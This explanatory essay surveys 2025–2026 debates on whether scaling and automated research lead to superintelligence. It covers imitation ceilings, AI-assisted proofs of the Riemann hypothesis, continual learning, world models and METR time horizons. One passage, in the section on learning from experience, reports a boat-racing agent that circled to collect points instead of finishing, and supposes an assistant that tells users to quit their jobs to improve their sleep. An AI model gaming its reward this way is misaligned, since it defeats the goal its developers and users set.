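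1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

If r is 1 or more, the total improvement has no limit. If r is 0.2, a fifth of that level, feedback adds only 25 per cent to the original improvement. If r is 0.5, feedback doubles the original improvement.

One of Naam's main pieces of evidence is that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. A shortage of computing for experiments, rather than of ideas or code, would explain this. But the number of experiments is a poor measure of progress if AI also helps researchers choose better ones. Naam also wrote that there was no sign of acceleration, but METR's estimate less than six weeks later counts against that. The estimate doesn't refute his larger claim, because a company could double its pace once and then stay at the new speed.

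Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, objects that automated research would improve only what it can measure. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Reed thinks AI systems become good at what they get to practise, and that for most work no record exists for them to practise on. Code on the internet is the work programmers do, but a book about winning an election only describes the work. He compares training on such descriptions to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

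Reed argues that learning more from each example wouldn't help if there are no examples. Simulations wouldn't help either, because an AI researcher in a data centre couldn't tell whether a new model had become better at politics or business. Even programming tests can mislead, and Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the software test SWE-bench. Some information, such as what customers will buy, doesn't exist until someone offers them the product. He therefore expects superintelligence to arrive slowly, as companies use AI across the economy and learn from the results.

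METR's findings fit this argument quite well because they mostly concern tasks with clear answers. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 fit it less well, because the model worked out the rules of private games it had not practised on. If AI researchers could extend that ability to messier tasks, a model could learn much of a new job while doing it and would need fewer examples beforehand. Reed replies that researchers would need a varied set of real problems to know whether a learning method worked. But Genewein and colleagues point out that regular use by millions or billions of people could supply a great deal of training data, so the practice on real problems that Reed considers necessary may already be under way.

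## Whether training on human work limits a model to human ideas

Reed's objection concerns work that nobody has recorded. Another objection, which applies even where records are plentiful, is that a model trained to predict what people wrote may never do better than those people.

### The case for a ceiling

Pretraining rewards a model for giving each next token the right probability. Suppose 70 per cent of the people who answer some question online get it right. A perfect predictor will give the right answer a probability of 70 per cent, and if it writes answers according to its probabilities, it will be wrong as often as people are. More parameters and data would only make the model imitate the people who wrote its training text more exactly, including their mistakes. It could still cover more subjects than any one of them, writing about chemistry like a chemist and about law like a lawyer,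 but it wouldn't be better at chemistry than the chemist.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI writer best known for warning about superintelligence, replied in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, someone can multiply 83 by 97 and write "8,051 = 83 × 97". A model processing the text from left to right gets 8,051 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. One of Yudkowsky's own examples is the results section of a scientific paper. Its author only had to write down what the experiment showed, but predicting the results would require enough knowledge of nature to work them out.

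So a model could keep getting better at predicting human text after passing the human level, but training may not get it that far. Lines like the one about 8,051 are rare, so learning to predict them hardly lowers the average loss. A very good predictor may also write worse than it could. If a prompt looks like a weak student's homework, for example, the most probable continuation contains a weak student's mistakes.

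Edwin Zhang and colleagues showed in *Transcendence* (2024) that a model can outplay everyone it learned from. They trained one network on online chess games between players rated up to 1,000, and another on games between players rated up to 1,300. Both networks played at about 1,500. The first was therefore about 500 points stronger than the best players it learned from, and a player with that lead can expect to score about 95 per cent.

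The networks managed this only when Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature, which makes a model pick its most probable move more often. Suppose that 40 per cent of weak players find the best move in some position, and 10 per cent make each of six different mistakes. A network that copies these frequencies finds the best move 40 per cent of the time, but one that always picks the most common move finds it every time. This is like taking a vote among the players, in which the best move wins because the other votes are split among the six mistakes.

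Like a vote among copies of one model, this fails when one mistake is more common than the right move. A third network, trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, did no better than those players, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were less varied. Voting can therefore make a model better than the people it learned from, but it can't produce a move that no player would consider, or a proof that no mathematician has thought of.

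The case for a ceiling is also only about pretraining. Reinforcement learning rewards a right answer even if no person would have given it.

### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues describe a more serious version of the objection, which they call the abstraction barrier and credit to their coauthor Alexander Lerchner. People formed concepts such as force by dealing with the physical world and then put them into words and symbols, whereas a language model starts with the words. According to the hypothesis, a model can absorb and recombine these concepts, but computation alone can't create a fundamentally new one, because that requires an "experiencing agent" to connect symbols with physical reality.

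If this is right, a model could far exceed people in speed and memory while using only concepts people had already formed. The rapid rise in test scores would then show how well models have mastered human knowledge but be a poor guide to progress beyond it. To get further, a system would have to form concepts from raw data, such as video or measurements, and check them against the world, so its progress would depend on the speed of experiments. Genewein and colleagues present this as an open question. They also think that a large group of AI systems might become superintelligent even if no single system could overcome this limit.

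The claim about experience is the weakest step in the argument. A robot with a camera can connect its symbols to the world whether or not it experiences anything. If it invents a new quantity that improves its predictions of what the camera will record, it has, for all practical purposes, formed a concept.

Chess provides a small counterexample to the idea that machines only recombine human concepts. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero, which was trained without human games, for strategic ideas that don't appear in human play. They then showed four grandmasters positions illustrating these ideas. All four got better at solving similar positions. However, a chessboard is already a set of symbols, so AlphaZero did not have to find its concepts in raw data.

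### Models trained on old text

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment in which a current model trains on the usual number of tokens, but only on scientific knowledge from before Isaac Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

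A model trained only on text up to 1680 probably couldn't find general relativity, but no person in 1680 could have either. Getting there from Newton's *Principia* took 228 years, many people and much better instruments. A fairer test would be whether the model could find Newton's laws, since much of what he needed was already in print, including Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's work on falling bodies. Demis Hassabis has proposed a similar test, in which the training text stops in 1911 and the model has to find general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

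Nobody can run the Newton test as described, because too little early text survives. The main transcribed collection of English books printed before 1700 has something like 1.5 billion words, or about 2 billion tokens, whereas DeepSeek's V4-Pro learned from 33 trillion tokens. Researchers who train models on old text have therefore chosen later cutoffs and small models:

- Daniel Göttlich and colleagues built Ranke-4B (2025), a set of models with 4 billion parameters each, for historical research. They trained them on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. The 1913 version doesn't know who Adolf Hitler was, which suggests that a cutoff can keep out later knowledge.
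- Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained talkie (2026), with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. It had never seen a computer program, but after a few examples in its prompt it could write some very short ones. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting letters, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus.
- Michael Hla trained a smaller model on text from before 1900 and described to it the experiments that led to modern physics. It sometimes answered that light comes in definite amounts of energy, which is the starting point of quantum theory. He thought it too small to do much real reasoning.

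Hla's result is the closest to the thought experiment, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem because he knew which experiments mattered, and choosing them was a large part of the original discovery. A few good answers among many poor ones could also be luck. Failures would be just as hard to interpret, since a model this small fails at most scientific reasoning even when trained on modern text. The abstraction barrier predicts that models trained on older text will fail at any size, but nobody has trained a large one.

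### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

Recent mathematics is a better test because models have found proofs that no person had found. The best known is of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a simple version. The number of primes up to n is close to what it would be if each number x had a 1 ÷ ln x chance of being prime, and the error is never much larger than √n. For n = 1,000,000, the estimate is about 78,630 primes and the true number is 78,498, so the error is about 130, well below √n, which is 1,000. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that certain zeros of a function called the zeta function all lie on a single line.

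In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a new result about the zeros while trying. In October, OpenAI released a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. It shows that no zero is more than 3/8 from the line, whereas mathematicians had previously known only that the distance was less than 1/2. They had long expected even this to require new concepts, but according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof required only hidden connections between existing ones.

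Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had also worked on the Euler equations, produced the full proof with Claude. It builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used around 1970 on an easier problem related to the hypothesis. Stepanov's method limits how many points a curve can have by constructing a polynomial that is zero several times at each point, as (x − 3)² is zero twice at x = 3. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If it is zero ten times at every point, there can be at most d ÷ 10 points, so more repeats give a tighter limit.

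Mathematicians find repeated zeros by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no derivatives, which had made the method very hard to use on the original hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an announcement in which Alpöge describes how he and Claude got around this. Alpöge proposed combining two quite different ideas from a simplified problem, and he found the part of the real problem that corresponded to it. This led them to theta lifts, an existing technique that turns one highly symmetric function into another. They would apply many lifts in a chain, each doing the job of one repeat.

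Claude worked out how long the chain should be. For a sum over the numbers up to X, it suggested about √X lifts, or 1,000 lifts when X is a million. Alpöge describes this as one of tens of such contributions and writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the finished argument. The chains of lifts, together with tools from several other parts of number theory, give an upper bound on a sum over the primes. Nearly all the difficulty is in proving this bound. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the line, the sum would eventually exceed the bound. A symmetry of the function then rules out zeros to the left.

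Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that current AI could not have done this alone. Claude's failure in August supports him, although by November Claude could also draw on ideas from OpenAI's October results. The only detailed account of who did what is Alpöge's own, and nobody has tried the same work with Claude and a less gifted mathematician. The case does show that a model can supply some of the decisive ideas in a major proof, as well as the routine calculation.

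### A proof that people can't yet read

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code proves the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already approved for Lean's mathematical library, and several independently written programs accepted every step. Two of those programs have been proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

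The proof was much easier to check than to read. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, says only one file contained comments. The final argument used 6.6 per cent of the code, and the rest built the tools it needed, many of which nobody had formalised in Lean before. Alpöge first said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

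On 25 November, Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff, again with Claude, published a shorter version of the proof. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, which Jay estimates would fill fewer than 1,300 pages. Rubinstein (2026) confirms in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the short version also passes every check. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems, but it relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.

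### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A model needed less help with another famous problem. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, which is about a billion for 30 variables and a billion billion for 60. Computer scientists had found faster methods, but all of them still multiplied the work by at least some fixed factor greater than 1 for each extra variable.

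The exponential time hypothesis held that every method must have this property. The algorithms that refuted it in October 2026 don't, because the average factor per variable approaches 1 as n grows. Refutations came from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

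This is strong evidence against the imitation ceiling. Most experts thought the hypothesis was probably true, and many papers assumed it. A model that reproduced the usual opinion in its training text would have described the search as hopeless. The voting that helped the chess networks would have made this worse, because most experts were wrong.

### What kinds of problems AI has solved

Famous cases may be unrepresentative, so the forum writer djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

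djbinder found no support for the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which can come from searching many cases without any new theory. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found a similar share, 78 out of 372, in the results that OpenAI released in October.

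Those 372 came from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI's model attempted, so it made no publishable progress on roughly nine out of ten. Perhaps the rest need only more computing or a better model. But if models can combine old concepts and can't form new ones, they would solve many problems quickly and then get stuck on the others. The results so far fit both explanations. The number of important problems that models solve over the next few years should help to distinguish between them.

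### New concepts or new combinations

These results refute the simple version of the ceiling, because no human text contained the proofs, but they are consistent with the abstraction barrier. The quasi-Riemann proof synthesized known ideas, and two days after the full proof appeared, Marcus had heard of no new concepts in it. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the full proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

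A model can achieve a lot by combining old ideas. If mathematics had 10,000 techniques, there would be about 50 million ways to choose two of them and 167 billion ways to choose three. A human mathematician masters only a small fraction of the techniques, so never considers most of the combinations. A model that knows nearly all the techniques, and can tell which combinations look promising, could produce superhuman results for a long time without any new concepts.

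It is also hard to distinguish a combination of old ideas from a new concept. Theta lifts and repeated zeros are both old, but using a chain of theta lifts in place of repeated zeros is new. Newton's theory of gravity also joined two familiar things, the fall of objects on Earth and the motion of the Moon. Without a clear test of novelty, evidence can't count against the claim that there is a barrier. One possible test is whether mathematicians name some part of the proof and use it on unrelated problems, as they do with important human ideas, but that will take years.

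Solving a famous problem used to be reasonable evidence of a new idea, because people usually had to find a new insight or method to do it. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, accepts that AI can now solve major problems but calls this only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. If AI companies treat the number of solved problems as a target, that number may stop being a good measure of understanding. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł similarly says that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the Riemann proof doesn't answer it.

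Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed. For example, the human proof that classifies the finite simple groups is thousands of pages long, too much for any one person to absorb fully. His reply is a good defence of long proofs, but it doesn't restore the old link between solving a problem and finding a new idea. The medallists' objection about that link also weakens djbinder's count as evidence about concepts, since the count only shows that problems were solved.

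### Fields without a proof checker

According to Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Marcus points out that Lean and its library are specific to mathematics and that equally strict checks are hard to get elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Marcus both expect progress to depend on testing, but they differ mainly about how much of the world's important work can be tested well enough.

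Checking proofs in Lean seems to matter even within mathematics. Aaronson noted in November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, while several without one had. Yet only 42 per cent of OpenAI's 372 October results had a complete certificate, and by 10 October the company had withdrawn just three and repaired 14. Four days is too short to find every error, but if few more turn up, models can often produce correct arguments without a program checking each step.

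In medicine or economics, a model could combine existing ideas just as widely, but a wrong idea can look as plausible as a right one until someone runs an experiment. The abstraction barrier would also be a bigger obstacle. Mathematicians had already put the concepts behind the 2026 proofs into symbols, whereas a biologist may have to work out which features of a cell are worth naming.

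## What critics say scaling leaves out

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Seventy-six per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because it came out before nearly all the results of 2025 and 2026. Respondents also had to decide for themselves whether training models to reason at length counted as scaling or as a new approach.

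Sceptics usually name something specific that they think more parameters, data and reasoning tokens can't supply. They most often mention learning on the job, an accurate model of the world, learning from experience instead of from text, and doing good work when nobody can easily check it.

### Learning after training

A model's parameters don't change while people use it. If a user corrects a mistake on Monday, the model may well repeat it on Tuesday unless the correction is in its prompt. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that this is a main reason companies can't hand whole jobs to language models. People become useful over months, as they notice their own failures and pick up small improvements. He compared working with a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing notes for the next beginner, a method that would fail however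 good the notes were.

Rich Sutton told Patel that September that language models are a dead end. He wants an agent that learns continually from what happens after it acts, so that it needs no separate training stage. Ilya Sutskever, whom Patel interviewed two months later, thinks models generalise far worse than people do. He aims to build a system like a very able fifteen-year-old, who knows little but can learn any job. He had this kind of problem in mind when he spoke of a return to an age of research, but he did not disclose how his company would solve it.

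Developers mostly get around fixed parameters by giving the model text. They can keep everything relevant in the prompt, which works well for an afternoon's task. But someone who reads and hears 150 words a minute for eight hours a day takes in 8.6 million words in 120 working days. That is roughly 11 million tokens, or 11 times as many as DeepSeek's V4-Pro accepts. A model can also write notes for later or search a store of documents (retrieval). Both suit facts, such as a customer's address, if the model records them or looks them up. They suit skills less well, because people can rarely put everything they know how to do into words. GPT-6 Astra's notes on ARC's games show that a model can write down some of what it needs to act well, but those games have far fewer rules than most jobs.

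The alternative is to keep training the model on its own work, but new training tends to damage old knowledge because the same parameters serve many purposes. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts, and its score on a separate set of factual questions fell by 89 per cent. When they added a large memory layer to the network and updated only the parts of that layer that the new facts used unusually heavily, the score fell by 11 per cent.

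Two results from January 2026 went further. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues gave one copy of a model a worked demonstration in its prompt, then trained a second copy, without the demonstration, to behave like the first. This moves a lesson from the prompt into the parameters, and their models learned several skills in a row without losing the earlier ones. Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues kept training gpt-oss-120b while it worked on a single open problem. The model improved the best known bound on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the training cost a few hundred dollars per problem. The method needs a program to score each attempt, and what the model learns applies mainly to that problem.

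Companies also have practical reasons to keep a model's parameters fixed. They would have to test the model again whenever it changed, and a model that learned from one customer might reveal that customer's secrets to another. Nevertheless, Cursor, whose programming software suggests users' next edits, has retrained the model behind those suggestions several times a day, using records of which ones users accepted.

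Neural networks can evidently learn after training, but none of these systems has learned a varied job over months as an employee does. If developers solve that problem, learning on the job could improve models much more than it improves people. Patel points out that copies of a model could work in every job in the economy and pool what they learned. He thinks this could produce a superintelligence even if the underlying algorithms stopped improving.

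### LeCun's alternative to predicting tokens

A world model predicts what will happen next, including the effects of an agent's actions. Yann LeCun thinks text contains too little information to learn a good one, and that predicting raw data is the wrong way to learn one from video. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but the possible next frames of a video are too many to list. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has about 10^24,000 versions. A network that has to predict pixels also wastes resources on unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

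LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), makes its predictions in a more abstract form:

1. An encoder turns the visible part of a video into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. A second encoder turns a hidden part of the video into another embedding.
3. A predictor estimates the hidden part's embedding from the visible part's.
4. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference between the estimate and the actual embedding.

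The encoders can therefore omit the leaves and keep the car driving past the tree. They could also give every video the same embedding, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. In LeCun's video models, the second encoder is a slowly updated average of the first and is not trained directly, which in practice prevents this.

To control a robot, the predictor also needs a proposed action as input. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. The user supplies a picture of the desired result. The program predicts the embedding that would follow each of many possible movements, starts the most promising one, then takes a new image and replans. Meta reported that robots picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new surroundings in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts.

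That result is useful and required little robot data, but it is far from general intelligence. Transformer reports that planning with such models still works only for fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to extend this work. Other companies, including Google DeepMind, build world models that do generate pixels. The head of one such company compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2. To collect more data, start-ups are paying people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry.

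### Whether token predictors already have world models

LeCun's alternative matters most if language models can't form world models of their own. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) defend a strong version of the claim that they can't. They describe a language model's writing as a random walk over a graph of words. They argue that more data and parameters make the walk's probabilities more accurate but never turn them into beliefs about the world. Retrieval, tools and external memory, in their view, make the system "more convincing rather than more knowing".

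A program that chooses each word at random could still calculate the probabilities from a detailed representation of the world, so the way a language model produces text doesn't show that it lacks one. Experiments are needed to find out whether a network contains such a representation.

Kenneth Li and colleagues did such an experiment in 2022 with Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. They trained a small transformer on 20 million games, each written as a list of moves. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, but 99.99 per cent of the moves the network predicted were legal. The researchers then trained a second network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with 26 per cent when it was given the activity of an untrained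 transformer.

A probe might find information that the network doesn't use. To test this, Li and colleagues altered the network's internal activity so that the probe would read one disc as the other colour. The network then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, which showed that it relied on a representation of the board it had formed by learning to predict moves.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less encouraging result in 2024 when they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks almost always proposed a legal next turn. But they often treated two routes that ended at the same junction differently, which a network with a correct map wouldn't do, because the same turns are possible from there. The researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' answers and found streets that don't exist, some of which would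 have had to pass over other streets. When they forced a wrong turn about once in every hundred turns, the share of journeys that one network completed correctly fell from nearly all to about two-thirds.

The training data may explain much of the difference between the two experiments. Li and colleagues' main network learned from random legal games, which reach a wide range of positions. Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on random routes through Manhattan formed a better map than one trained on sensible journeys, though it also had many more routes to learn from. Someone who always takes the best route to work can drive it perfectly without knowing the neighbouring streets. Accurate prediction on ordinary data is therefore weak evidence of a coherent world model. More data of the same kind may not make the model much more coherent, but more varied data might, and adding it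 would still be a form of scaling.

Yuan and Chua (2026), in *Situation Perception*, argue that superintelligence requires the ability to build a simulation of a situation, act on it and revise it, and that language models lack this ability. One of their proposed tests is to learn an unfamiliar game without a manual by acting, failing and inferring the rules. ARC-AGI-3 tests nearly the same thing, and GPT-6 Astra has since done it in private games using notes in text. Astra may be using a simulation of the kind they describe, in which case a language model can acquire one. If it isn't, passing their test doesn't show that a model has the ability.

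### Learning from experience instead of from text

In April 2025, Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero at DeepMind, published *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. The essay argues that AI systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. An agent would have one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of a chatbot's many short conversations. Its rewards would come from measurements of the world. A health assistant, for example, could learn from its user's sleep and resting heart rate. People could still give feedback, but on results, since someone who has eaten a cake can judge the recipe better than someone who has only read it.

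Silver and Sutton also worry that imitation passes on mistaken ways of thinking. A model that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might explain physics by the actions of spirits, and it would have to test its predictions to find out that this was wrong. The abstraction barrier is a related worry, but Silver and Sutton think a machine could get past it by experimenting.

Silver left DeepMind in 2026 and raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to reach superintelligence without imitating human data. His best evidence is from Go. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol after learning partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself, later won all 100 games against that version.

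Go is unusually easy to learn from nothing, however, because even random play ends in a win for someone. Random typing would practically never produce a working program, because only a tiny fraction of the about 10³⁹⁵ ways to fill 200 characters from an ordinary keyboard do anything useful. A model that started this way might never get its first reward. Pretraining on human text solves this problem, because a model that first learns to imitate programmers gets some of its attempts right. Patel replied similarly to Sutton, comparing human text to the fossil fuels people needed to develop something better. Sutton objects that methods that begin with human knowledge have repeatedly held researchers back.

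Rewards from the real world can also be slow or misleading. A health assistant would get few clear results per user each year. Transformer recalls that OpenAI once trained an agent to race a boat in a video game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. An assistant rewarded for improving users' sleep could likewise advise them to quit their jobs. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' feedback change which measurements count. This would help if users noticed the problem.

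Developers already combine the two approaches, so the remaining dispute is whether human text gives a system a useful start or limits what it can become. Outside games and similar simulations, no system trained without human data has yet matched one trained with it.

### The Remote Labor Index

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, so critics expect much slower progress on other tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives them some support, because it found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics.

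The Remote Labor Index tests AI on work that people have to judge. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the index has 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of at least 25 hours each. Evaluators compare the AI's result with a paid professional's, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

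When the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Within eight months, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent, according to the center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

This rules out the strongest version of the criticism, that models improve only where a program can grade their answers. But agents still failed to match the professional on most projects. Freelance projects also come with a written brief, so they leave out deciding what needs doing, which is part of many jobs.

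### Time horizons

METR measures progress by how long a task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt each task, AI agents attempt it several times, and METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time. In simplified form:

odds of success = (horizon ÷ task length)^s

where s is how steeply the odds fall as tasks get longer. The horizon is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If it is 40 hours and s is 1, the odds on a 10-hour task are 4 to 1, a success rate of 80 per cent. The horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can work unattended.

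Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). Growth then sped up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought this was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error. METR published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would grow tenfold a year and reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months.

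The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. However, a plausible systematic error could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

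METR's human testers are also new to each task, like a recent hire. Someone who knows the project would finish sooner, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. Comparing agents with newcomers leaves out much of the advantage people get from learning on the job, an ability Patel thinks models lack.

### Results from inside companies

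OpenAI has estimated how often its agents complete employees' research tasks without help, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents failed on more than half of the tasks that would take a person an afternoon, although METR's time horizons had reached about a week. In October, the agents' success rate ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

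Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on misleading charts. He estimates that METR's trend implies a horizon of 26.7 hours in September at 80 per cent reliability. That is 133 times his estimate of about 12 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI. When he compares the same models, the gap is 33-fold.

OpenAI's figures support Naam's view of the level of ability more than his view of its growth. In March, doubling a task's length roughly halved the odds of success. By that measure, the improvement by October was equivalent to one and a half to two doublings in task length, or one every four to five months, which is not far from METR's trend. Reliability on short tasks seems to have improved much less. Extrapolating from the same figures, agents could complete tasks of about 13 minutes with 80 per cent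 reliability in March and about 16 minutes in October. These are rough calculations from four numbers, and they assume that employees gave the agents similar work in both months.

Some real tasks also fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing password. If a quarter of tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 80 per cent reliability at any length. Naam's comparison would then exaggerate the gap in ability, but a company using the agent would still face the failures.

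Epoch AI found a similar shortfall when it tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October scored 65 per cent on average. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

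Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks in METR's November report that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas the models of a year earlier were clearly below it. These abilities are improving too, but METR expects that measuring how fast will remain difficult.

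### Predictions that failed and predictions still open

Some of the most specific predictions of failure have turned out wrong. In January 2022 LeCun said that no language model, however large, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, models could answer such questions. He has also argued that small errors must make long answers go wrong. But models now reach correct proofs after more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning, because they can notice and fix mistakes.

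LeCun's broader prediction, that scaling language models alone won't produce human-level AI, is harder to settle. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an AGI, by which he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. This definition excludes physical work and most whole jobs. But developers have added so much reinforcement learning since LeCun made his prediction that he could accept Mollick's description and still say that scaling alone did not produce such a system.

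Patel's forecasts are easier to check because he gave dates. In 2025 he expected that by 2028 an AI would be able to do a small company's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He thought AI would need until 2032 to learn any office job as easily as a person does.
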